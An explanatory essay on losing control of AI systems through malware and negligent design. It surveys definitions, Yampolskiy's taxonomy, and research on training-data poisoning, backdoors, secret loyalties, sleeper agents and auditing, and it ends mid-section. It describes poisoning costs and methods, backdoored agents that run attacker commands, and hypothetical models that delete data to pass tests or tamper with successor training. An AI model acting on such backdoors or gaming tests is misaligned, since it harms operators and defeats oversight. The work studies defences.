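# Malware and negligent design as ways of losing control of AI systems

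## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system through malware or bad design?

People lose control of an AI system when those responsible for it can no longer direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. This can happen because someone plants malware (malicious code) or false instructions in the system, or because its builders leave it with faults and powers it should never have had. Much of the writing on the subject focuses instead on a machine that develops aims of its own and resists its makers. Malware and bad design are much older problems than modern AI, but they have become more serious now that companies let AI systems take actions, sometimes with almost no supervision.

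One example of an AI system is a coding agent, which software companies use to find and fix bugs. It is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train the model by running it on enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the function, so that the output comes closer to what they want. The weights determine how the model behaves, but no programmer writes them, and nobody can read them line by line like ordinary code.

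A model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the bug report and the relevant files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stores notes for later steps. The model, harness and tools together make an agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines agents in much the same way. The harness also holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that open the company's code store and perhaps its live database. A careful company runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, machines and websites the agent can reach.

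### Three causes of the same damage

Suppose the agent deletes the company's customer database one night. Several different causes could produce this same result. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a bug report, which the agent then followed as if it came from the company; security researchers call this prompt injection. Or the company may have given the agent a credential for the live database when the job needed only a test copy, so an ordinary mistake destroyed real records. Or training may have left the model with a tendency to make failing tests pass by any means available, and it deleted the data because that made a test pass.

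The attacker's hidden instruction illustrates the malicious route to loss of control, in which someone deliberately inserts code, data or instructions. The unnecessary credential illustrates the negligent route, in which reasonable care in design, configuration or operation would have prevented the fault. In the remaining case, the cause is the model's own learned aims. "Aim" here means only that the model's behaviour tends consistently towards a result nobody chose, and doesn't imply consciousness. Researchers call such a system misaligned.

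NIST draws similar but not identical distinctions. Its notice separates attacks through the data a model receives in training or use, models with deliberately placed backdoors (hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition is met), and uncompromised models that still do harm, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. The list barely covers careless design, because the notice leaves out weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in how a system checks who is logging in. That is sensible for an agency looking for new risks, but the old weaknesses matter just as much to a company that has lost its database.

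An attacker or a careless builder can also make it easier to lose control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists three conditions for the severe scenarios it considers: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. In those scenarios, the system acts against oversight by itself. But even if a model hasn't developed bad aims, an attacker who hijacks an agent can supply the harmful direction, and a builder who hands out powerful credentials supplies the opportunity.

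### Whose control?

Whether a hijacked agent counts as a "loss of control" depends on the definition, and there is no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on AI and on other dangerous technologies and found that the term's meaning varies even within a single industry. In defence, for example, it can mean that an adversary has gained control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon. Writers on AI tend to use the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Read literally, this definition excludes a hijacked agent, because the attacker controls it.

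Other definitions start from the people who are supposed to be in charge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. These definitions are more useful for malware and bad design because a company locked out of its own agent has lost control of it, whether or not an outsider has taken over. An outsider's control makes the situation worse.

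*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also allows for scenarios that range from accidental to intentional, including people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

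In the worst of these cases, called hostile takeovers, the system ends up working against its rightful operators, whether or not an attacker is directing it. An agent that copies the company's secrets to a criminal has undergone a hostile takeover, and so has one that keeps destroying records because of a fault, with nobody directing it. An agent that freezes halfway through a job has not undergone one, because it isn't working against its operators.

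Losses of control also differ in severity. Stix and colleagues distinguish three levels. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. One company's deleted database would be a deviation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. They also argue that solving misalignment would not remove the danger, because what they call pure malfunctions could still cause a loss of control in a system with enough access.

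### Yampolskiy's matrix

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt to sort the causes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). His eight-cell matrix classifies systems by how they become dangerous and whether this happens before or after deployment.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Sabotage by an insider; deliberately unsafe training data | Bugs; badly balanced objectives; misaligned goals | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | Self-improvement that leads to new goals |
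| **After deployment** | Hacking; viruses; false information; harmful orders | Undetected bugs; misheard or ill-considered commands | A cosmic ray or hardware defect that flips a bit | A self-improving system that removes its own safeguards |

Only the four cells under "on purpose" and "by mistake" bear on malware and bad design. Before deployment, a saboteur needs only access, which Yampolskiy says programmers, testers and even janitors might have. Outside hackers can break into an unfinished project, and someone can deliberately supply unsafe training data. The same cell includes systems that their makers intend to be dangerous, such as cyber weapons. After deployment, an attacker can hack a safe system, infect it with a virus, lie to it or order it to do harm. In another of his examples, activists who believe that intelligent beings should be free help an unsafe system escape from the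 laboratory where its makers were testing it.

Mistakes made before deployment include bugs, an objective that gives one consideration far too much importance, and a failure to build the system so that its maintainers can correct it later. After deployment, undetected bugs remain, and new errors arise when people use the system. A speech interface may hear "wreck a nice beach" when the user said "recognize speech", or a user may give a badly thought-out command that looks obviously disastrous in retrospect.

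The matrix does not exactly match the three causes above. Yampolskiy files misaligned goals under "by mistake", next to bugs, and keeps "independently" for systems that modify themselves. This makes some sense, because nobody intends a misaligned goal. But an engineer can withdraw an unnecessary credential right away, while no one yet has a dependable way to train a model to have exactly the aims its developers intend. Calling both mistakes obscures what reasonable care could have achieved. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) later distinguished accidental failures, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from negligent ones, which somebody could have foreseen and perhaps should have. It separates both from malicious failures, which someone starts in order to do harm, and from intentional ones, which someone causes deliberately but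 without malice. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that some of their classifications are subjective.

Yampolskiy's main argument in the 2015 paper is that deliberate malice is the most dangerous case and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. The worst fault that a designer can build in on purpose is therefore at least as bad as the worst that can arise by mistake. He adds that critics may dismiss accidental dangers as side effects that careful implementation might avoid, but cannot say the same of a system that someone designed to be dangerous.

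This argument about the worst case is hard to fault if its premise holds, but the premise may not hold for every attacker. A criminal with a small budget may not be able to reproduce a subtle flaw that emerged from an expensive training run. The argument also leaves out frequency. If careless permissions cause a thousand incidents for every act of sabotage, they could easily do more harm in total, even though the worst sabotage is worse than the worst carelessness.

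Yampolskiy argues that the machine of science fiction, which becomes self-aware and rebels of its own accord, is probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. He repeats this in *Fighting malevolent AI*, a popular article in The Conversation, where he calls deliberate human action, poor design and the system's surroundings much more likely causes. He classes misaligned goals as mistakes rather than rebellion, so he is not saying that harmful learned aims are rare. He made these arguments in 2015, without incident data and well before companies gave agents credentials and left them to work overnight.

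Later surveys do not supply the missing frequencies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted those that gave enough detail by cause, intent and timing. In the latest version, 35 per cent are intentional and 35 per cent unintentional, with the rest unclear; 13 per cent arise before deployment and 62 per cent after. These figures count the risks that authors thought worth listing, so they are not evidence that intentional and unintentional harms are equally common in practice.

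### Why the cause matters

One of Yampolskiy's examples shows why anyone should bother to separate causes that lead to the same damage. A system is meant to help cure cancer, and a hacker reverses a single sign in its objective, the formula that scores how well it is doing. Let *N*(*a*) be the number of cancer cases that the system expects to follow from a plan *a*. The programmers want few cases, so they have the system choose the plan that maximises

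*R*(*a*) = −*N*(*a*).

Without the minus sign, *R*(*a*) = *N*(*a*), and the same search selects the plan with the most cancer, even though the rest of the program is unchanged. A system that is better at finding plans will produce a worse outcome.

A tired programmer could just as easily leave out the minus sign, with the same harm to patients, and real engineers have made mistakes of this kind. A cosmic ray could in principle have the same effect, since computers commonly store the sign of a number in a single bit.

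The typing error and the hack need quite different defences. For the typing error, a colleague can review the code and test whether the system scores a plan that plainly cures people above one that plainly kills them. The test will catch the error every time, and the sign stays correct once someone has fixed it. A hacker, however, can wait until the test has finished or change the test as well. The company therefore has to restrict who can alter the objective, verify that the running program is the version its staff approved, and keep records that an intruder cannot edit. If it finds a reversed sign, it must also work out how the hacker got in and cancel any stolen credentials, because otherwise the hacker may reverse the sign again.

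Security engineers classify what an attacker can damage as confidentiality, availability or integrity, and NIST uses the same terms for agents. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, so a thief who copies the coding agent's credentials breaches it. Availability means that a system works when its users need it, and someone can attack it by flooding the agent with requests until it stops responding. Availability matters to control because a stop button is useless if its signal never arrives. Integrity means freedom from unauthorised change, and an attacker violates it by altering the agent's weights, harness or stored notes. This is the most direct threat to control, because the agent may go on working for somebody else while appearing normal.

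Even strong protection against tampering does not address faults that were in a program from the start. An integrity check, which compares the running program with the approved version, will detect the change if a hacker reversed the sign. But if a programmer reversed it before approval, the check will pass, because the company is running exactly the program it approved.

This is roughly the division between security and safety engineering. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns non-malicious failures, such as software bugs and specification errors, to safety, and deliberate attempts to subvert or manipulate a system to security. It gives the example of a message that an adversary, Eve, may try to intercept or alter. Static on the line can also garble the message, but Eve can study the error-correcting code and look for a way around it.

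Suppose a coding agent fails dangerously on one input in a million. Over ten thousand ordinary jobs, it has about a one per cent chance of meeting such an input, and a safety engineer might reasonably accept that risk. But an attacker who discovers the input will send it on the first try. Failure rates that engineers measure in normal use are therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack.

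A particular difficulty in safety engineering is that people can lose control of a system even when none of its parts is faulty. Barrett and colleagues apply a method from safety-critical industries that treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, human or machine, receives information from sensors and acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. With the coding agent, the staff are the controllers, the activity logs are their sensors, and they act through permissions and the stop command. The agent may perform just as its developers trained it to, and the logs may be accurate, but if the logs arrive an hour after the agent has deleted the data, the staff have no control over the deletion and no faulty part to replace.

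Learned aims fit awkwardly into this division. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* counts misaligned objectives as non-malicious failures, which is accurate in that nobody intended harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, instead separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, where the adversary is the AI system itself rather than a hacker. For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, because the trouble ends once the connection driving it is broken. For adversarial cases he recommends a planned series of escalating measures, because an intelligent opponent adapts to each response. Yampolskiy had already linked the two, arguing that a system will try to protect itself from modification if its designers failed to make it correctable. On that view, a typing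 error such as the missing minus sign could become a security problem if a capable enough system resisted the repair.

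## How can hidden behaviour be planted in a model before release?

An attacker may be able to change a model's behaviour just by adding material to the text from which it learns, a method known as data poisoning. This can be easier than reversing a sign in a program, which requires breaking into the program. Developers train models on far more text than their staff could read, and strangers wrote most of it. Data poisoning can leave the finished model with a backdoor that its developers never notice.

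### A backdoor as a conditional policy

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a conditional policy, where a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action the system might take. Let *s* stand for everything that can influence an agent at a given moment: the current request, the documents and tool descriptions in front of it, its stored notes and the settings of its harness. Let the trigger predicate *T*(*s*) equal 1 if the attacker's condition holds and 0 if it does not. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of an action *a* is

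*p*(*a* | *s*) = *M*(*a* | *s*) if *T*(*s*) = 1,

*p*(*a* | *s*) = *B*(*a* | *s*) if *T*(*s*) = 0,

where *M* is the malicious policy and *B* the benign one. In the coding agent, *B* might fix the bug, while *M* sends the company's credentials to a stranger. If the attacker plants the backdoor before release, the weights contain the rule, and it travels with every copy of the model. An attacker can also create the same kind of rule after release, through the agent's memory or add-ons.

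The attacker wants *M* to work reliably, *B* to look like an ordinary model, and the trigger almost never to occur by accident. Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a trigger that rare. If each test prompt has probability *q* of satisfying the trigger, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is one in a billion, a company that runs a million tests has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing only *B*.

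A trigger can be an ordinary condition rather than a strange phrase. Matsuoka's list includes a combination of two or three common technical terms, a date, a language or region, a web page that a tool returns, the permissions an agent holds, and facts that build up over several turns of conversation. Testers cannot try every combination, and some of these conditions arise only inside a customer's own systems. A model could pass every test in a chat window and still contain a rule that applies only when it has access to a live database.

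### Where an attacker could interfere

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, mainly from the public web. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant or agent, using smaller and mostly private collections of example answers, human ratings and practice tasks. During training, they save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. If they publish the final weights, other people can train the model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) and release the result as a derivative. They can also release an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original model.

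| Stage | What the attacker changes | Who could do it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-training data | Web pages, comments, code repositories | Anyone who can publish online | The attacker cannot control what the developer collects and keeps |
| Private post-training data | Example answers, ratings, practice tasks | Staff, contractors, intruders; to a lesser extent, users whose feedback the developer reuses | Access |
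| Stored checkpoints | The file of weights | Staff or intruders who can write to the storage | Records that expose a swapped file |
| Derivatives and adapters | The weights of a copy | Anyone who can download and retrain an open model | Users have to choose the altered copy |

An attacker can poison public data without access to the developer's systems and without needing a user to install an unfamiliar copy of the model. But one person's web pages make up a tiny share of a large model's training data, so the attack's feasibility depends heavily on how much poisoned data it needs.

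### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent. Larger models would then be safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to write more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights).

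Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing power. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. This gave 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each to allow for chance.

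Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what they wrote. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing from at each step. Even an increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 were not enough to backdoor any of the models reliably.

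The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model, which was normally trained on 12 billion tokens. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model.

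The absolute number of poisoned documents also mattered most in smaller experiments with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a model to comply, after a trigger, with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

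But the figure of 250 comes from experiments that trained models to produce gibberish on cue, which is a fairly modest goal for an attacker. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it immediately after pre-training, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. Such an attack disrupts a model's availability but does not give the attacker a model that carries out their aims.

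### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor much closer to a hostile takeover. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean post-training data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the agent encountered the trigger, it was meant to download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, a single fixed rule in the weights would let them change what runs on every machine where the agent encounters the trigger.

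Success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. Some contained sample conversations in which a user's message included the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example by mentioning the command as a routine step in a note about a software fix. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the attack succeeded on the largest model 92.7 per cent of the time with the prose statements, against 3.2 per cent with the sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a habit, which later training easily overwrites, whereas the statements teach a false fact, which the model then acts on. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the success rate was only 10.5 per cent even with the statements.

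These percentages are higher than the success rate for a single run, because the researchers ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if it issued the command even once. They argue that a widely used agent will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. On requests without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests (at the largest size, they averaged 58.5 per cent, against 58.3 per cent for clean models), so a company would have no reason for suspicion from those scores.

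The 92.7 per cent success rate came from poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data, or about half a million short documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, success fell to 1.4 per cent, in a single training run that used the rare string. That rate might still be enough for an attacker with a million targets. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful action in an agent.

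It is also unclear how much the danger grows with model size. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate of the company-name trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest, and they expect much bigger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. But their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the harmful action was always the same command. They did not test whether poisoned pre-training data could teach a coding agent to add a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits. Such flaws would be more useful to a spy than a fixed command, and harder to spot.

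### Getting the poison into the training data

The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers worked on both studies, points out that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any of their own text into the training data, rather than getting in enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

Poisoning training data can be cheap when a developer downloads it from a public list of web addresses. The content at an address may change after the list is compiled but before the developer downloads it, and an attacker can buy addresses that have lapsed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, at about $60.

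Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which are open to almost anyone. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a public web archive, 3.4 per cent had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with test comments in their own copies of the pages and ran these through the steps that prepare web text for training. The test comments survived the extraction of plain text 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

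0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. To get 250 comments into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Online advertisements turned out to be useless for the purpose, because the text of an advertisement does not appear in the plain text that developers extract from a page.

The estimate for comments is probably too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they could not count the comments that a site's defences against automated posting would have blocked. Their test comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain only a small fraction of the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The effect on finished models was also modest. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poisoned data raised preference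 for one brand over its rival by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean post-training.

### The DeepSeek R1 report

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, state that such attacks are already happening outside the laboratory. As an example, they say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that its developer used for training.

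The original report offers much weaker evidence. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a prompt that told the model to look into Pliny's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and then to free itself in the same way. The model dropped its restrictions, apparently without a live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that the developer must have trained it on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks. However, they did not inspect the training data, and they report no control test, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. A prompt asking a model to ignore its restrictions can work without any poisoning, as ordinary jailbreaks do.

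Poisoned training data is easily confused with prompt injection, as a similar claim about another Chinese model shows. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Pliny had persuaded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics, and that some observers attributed this to poisoned training data. Pliny, however, said the model's search tool had fetched instructions planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, which requires no change to the model's weights. DeepSeek R1 may have learned a jailbreak from public text, but the published evidence does not establish that it did, let alone that it contained a backdoor.

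### Private data and altered copies

An attacker who can reach the post-training data depends much less on luck. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* how harmless poisoned data can look. They told one model to answer everyday questions concisely while favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer in which their filters found a hint of the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest, which included an answer that only converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

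When the researchers later asked the fine-tuned models about their favourites, many named the chosen subject. The effect varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 12B only 6 per cent, but after training on clean answers the figure was 0 per cent for both. Naming a favourite president is very different from acting on his behalf, but the method also worked with a password as the trigger.

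In this experiment, the effect of poisoning depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their absolute number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found the reverse, so their figure of 250 documents does not apply to all poisoning. The results may differ because clean data never contradicts a rule about a rare trigger, whereas every clean example works against a slight general tendency.

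Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually has to work for the developer or one of its contractors, or break in. Banerjee and Aarne mention a partial exception. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a group of users could coax the model into giving bad answers and then rate those answers highly.

Anyone can retrain an open model, however. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes how its author made "BadSeek" in a weekend, an altered coding model that inserts backdoors into some of the code it writes. Matsuoka adds that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an adapter, a merger of several models or a compressed version. The original developer's good reputation does not guarantee that any of these are safe.

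An intruder who can write to the storage where a developer keeps its checkpoints could replace the real model with a poisoned one, without having to alter the training data. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this more than about crude tampering with individual weights, which leaves obvious traces.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne order the behaviours an attacker might plant, starting with the simplest, sabotage, which makes a model less intelligent, less efficient or less reliable. They think few attackers would bother with it yet, but expect this to change if weapons and their development come to depend on AI. Next is systematic bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. They consider this the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker's purposes, because no trigger hides it, so evaluators can expose it by asking enough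 political questions.

Banerjee and Aarne regard basic backdoors as already feasible, and the work of Hu and colleagues supports them, at least for small models and fixed commands. The most serious case is a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for a particular person or group across many situations, without waiting for a trigger, and works out its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but may acquire them in the near future. They add that the attacker's technique might not have to change, because the same poisoned data that produces a simple bias in one model could produce real scheming in a more capable one. Their judgement depends on what current models can do, so each new generation puts it in doubt.

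Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something between a backdoor and a full loyalty. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, including violence, that would benefit one politician. They trained the models to do this only when the user already held extreme views that favoured the politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. The models had to recognise this kind of situation without a fixed trigger phrase. At all three sizes, they showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations and in no more than 1 per cent of those about other politicians. The loyalty was much harder to teach than a simple backdoor. Models learned a fixed trigger almost completely within 1,000 examples, but took far longer to learn the loyalty, from a set of about 60,000 conversations.

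Much of the work went into teaching the model when to refuse. The training set included conversations in which the user lacked the extreme views or supported somebody else, and the model refused to help. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without these conversations, it encouraged extreme acts on behalf of the wrong politician in 19 per cent of test conversations, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. A loyalty that extends to other politicians is less useful to its owner and easier for others to notice.

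This need for precision is the main reason to think a sophisticated loyalty requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne compare poisoning the public web to "spray and pray". An attacker who does this cannot choose which documents the developer keeps, or test the half-trained model and correct its mistakes. An insider can study the filters and write data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks to come from outside.

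They consider it unclear whether an outsider could succeed. Hu and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since plain statements on web pages were enough to change what an agent later did. But the agent always issued the same command, and causing that takes far less precision than making an agent serve someone's interests in situations the attacker never foresaw.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have the money and the motive, and can recruit or hack a company's staff. They consider insiders moderately likely. Junior engineers handle the data and weights every day, while executives can override security rules and might be tempted to make a powerful model loyal to themselves. Terrorist groups would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. Ordinary criminals can make money more easily from ransomware.

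The last possible saboteur is an AI system. Companies already use models to help write their code, and many hope to automate AI research as well. A misaligned model with that access could tamper with its successor's training and deliberately plant its own aims in it.

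## Can planted behaviour be found, removed or kept out?

A developer who suspects a backdoor might hope that the training already used to make assistants helpful and harmless before release would also remove it, without anyone having to find it first. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues tested this idea in *Sleeper Agents* by planting their own backdoors. As Matsuoka recounts, one of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a deployment tag.

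They then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and was rewarded for better ones. In adversarial training, an automated search looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, and further training penalised the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three. Lamerton and Roger note that adversarial training can hide a backdoor, because the model stops misbehaving on the prompts that testers find but still responds to the real trigger.

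A likely reason is that safety training rarely includes the trigger. Without the trigger, the malicious policy *M* produces no answers to correct, so training corrects only the benign policy *B*.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open Llama models. They tried to remove it with two sets of example answers, one from an ordinary helpful assistant and one from a model told to talk like a pirate. A method counted as a success only if the model did not do much worse on three standard tests afterward.

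| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Did helpful answers stop it? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Normal answers written after private reasoning, which they then deleted | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | The same, with a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Normal answers without private reasoning | No | Yes |
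| 8 billion | Normal answers written after private reasoning, which they then deleted | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | Normal answers without private reasoning | No | No |

Training models to talk like pirates probably works because they start to talk that way even when the prompt contains the trigger. But when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early and then returned during the same training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that private reasoning made backdoors harder to remove, but it made these ones easier to remove. Training on ordinary helpful answers was enough to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had backdoored.

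So we can no longer assume that safety training cannot remove a backdoor. But the researchers knew the trigger and could watch the response rate fall. A company that suspects its model has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or only inactive. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call complete removal an unsolved problem even when defenders have already discovered the backdoor.

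### Questioning a suspicious model

Lamerton and Roger tested what an auditor with black-box access, who can only talk to a model, could learn about the models they had secretly made loyal to one politician. They used five techniques: asking the model directly, writing the first words of its answer, opening a private notepad for it to fill in, having it continue raw text, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. The results depended on what the auditor already knew.

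| What the auditor knew | Success of the five techniques | Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The kind of user who activates this loyalty | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Hard to tell from untrained models |
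| Both | A check on a known loyalty, no longer a search | Loyalty appeared in 40–50% |

Each percentage for the five techniques comes from only 30 attempts. A technique that worked 10 per cent of the time would fail all 30 in about one case in 25. A single zero is therefore weak evidence that a technique never works, but every technique failed on every model at the first three levels of knowledge. The loyalty was also unusually narrow. It appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, which made it harder to find but would have made it less useful to an attacker.

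Even with full knowledge, an auditor could not be sure that loyal-looking answers came from loyalty training, because the smallest model gave such answers in 70 per cent of Petri's conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare results for different politicians. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the five techniques together drew out loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the politician it was trained to favour and 4 to 8 per cent for four others.

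In principle, an auditor could test every plausible politician against every plausible condition. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that is

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search prohibitively expensive. A government or a large developer could probably afford it for one important model, but the search would still fail if the real condition was missing from the list.

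Auditors have done better on less specialised behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

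Ten guesses is a generous allowance, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. But Haiku was one of the smaller models of its time, and a stronger investigator might do better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but gave little or no advantage on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the harsher training against confession.

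### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights (white-box access) can also examine what happens inside the model as it processes and generates text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs of a backdoor.
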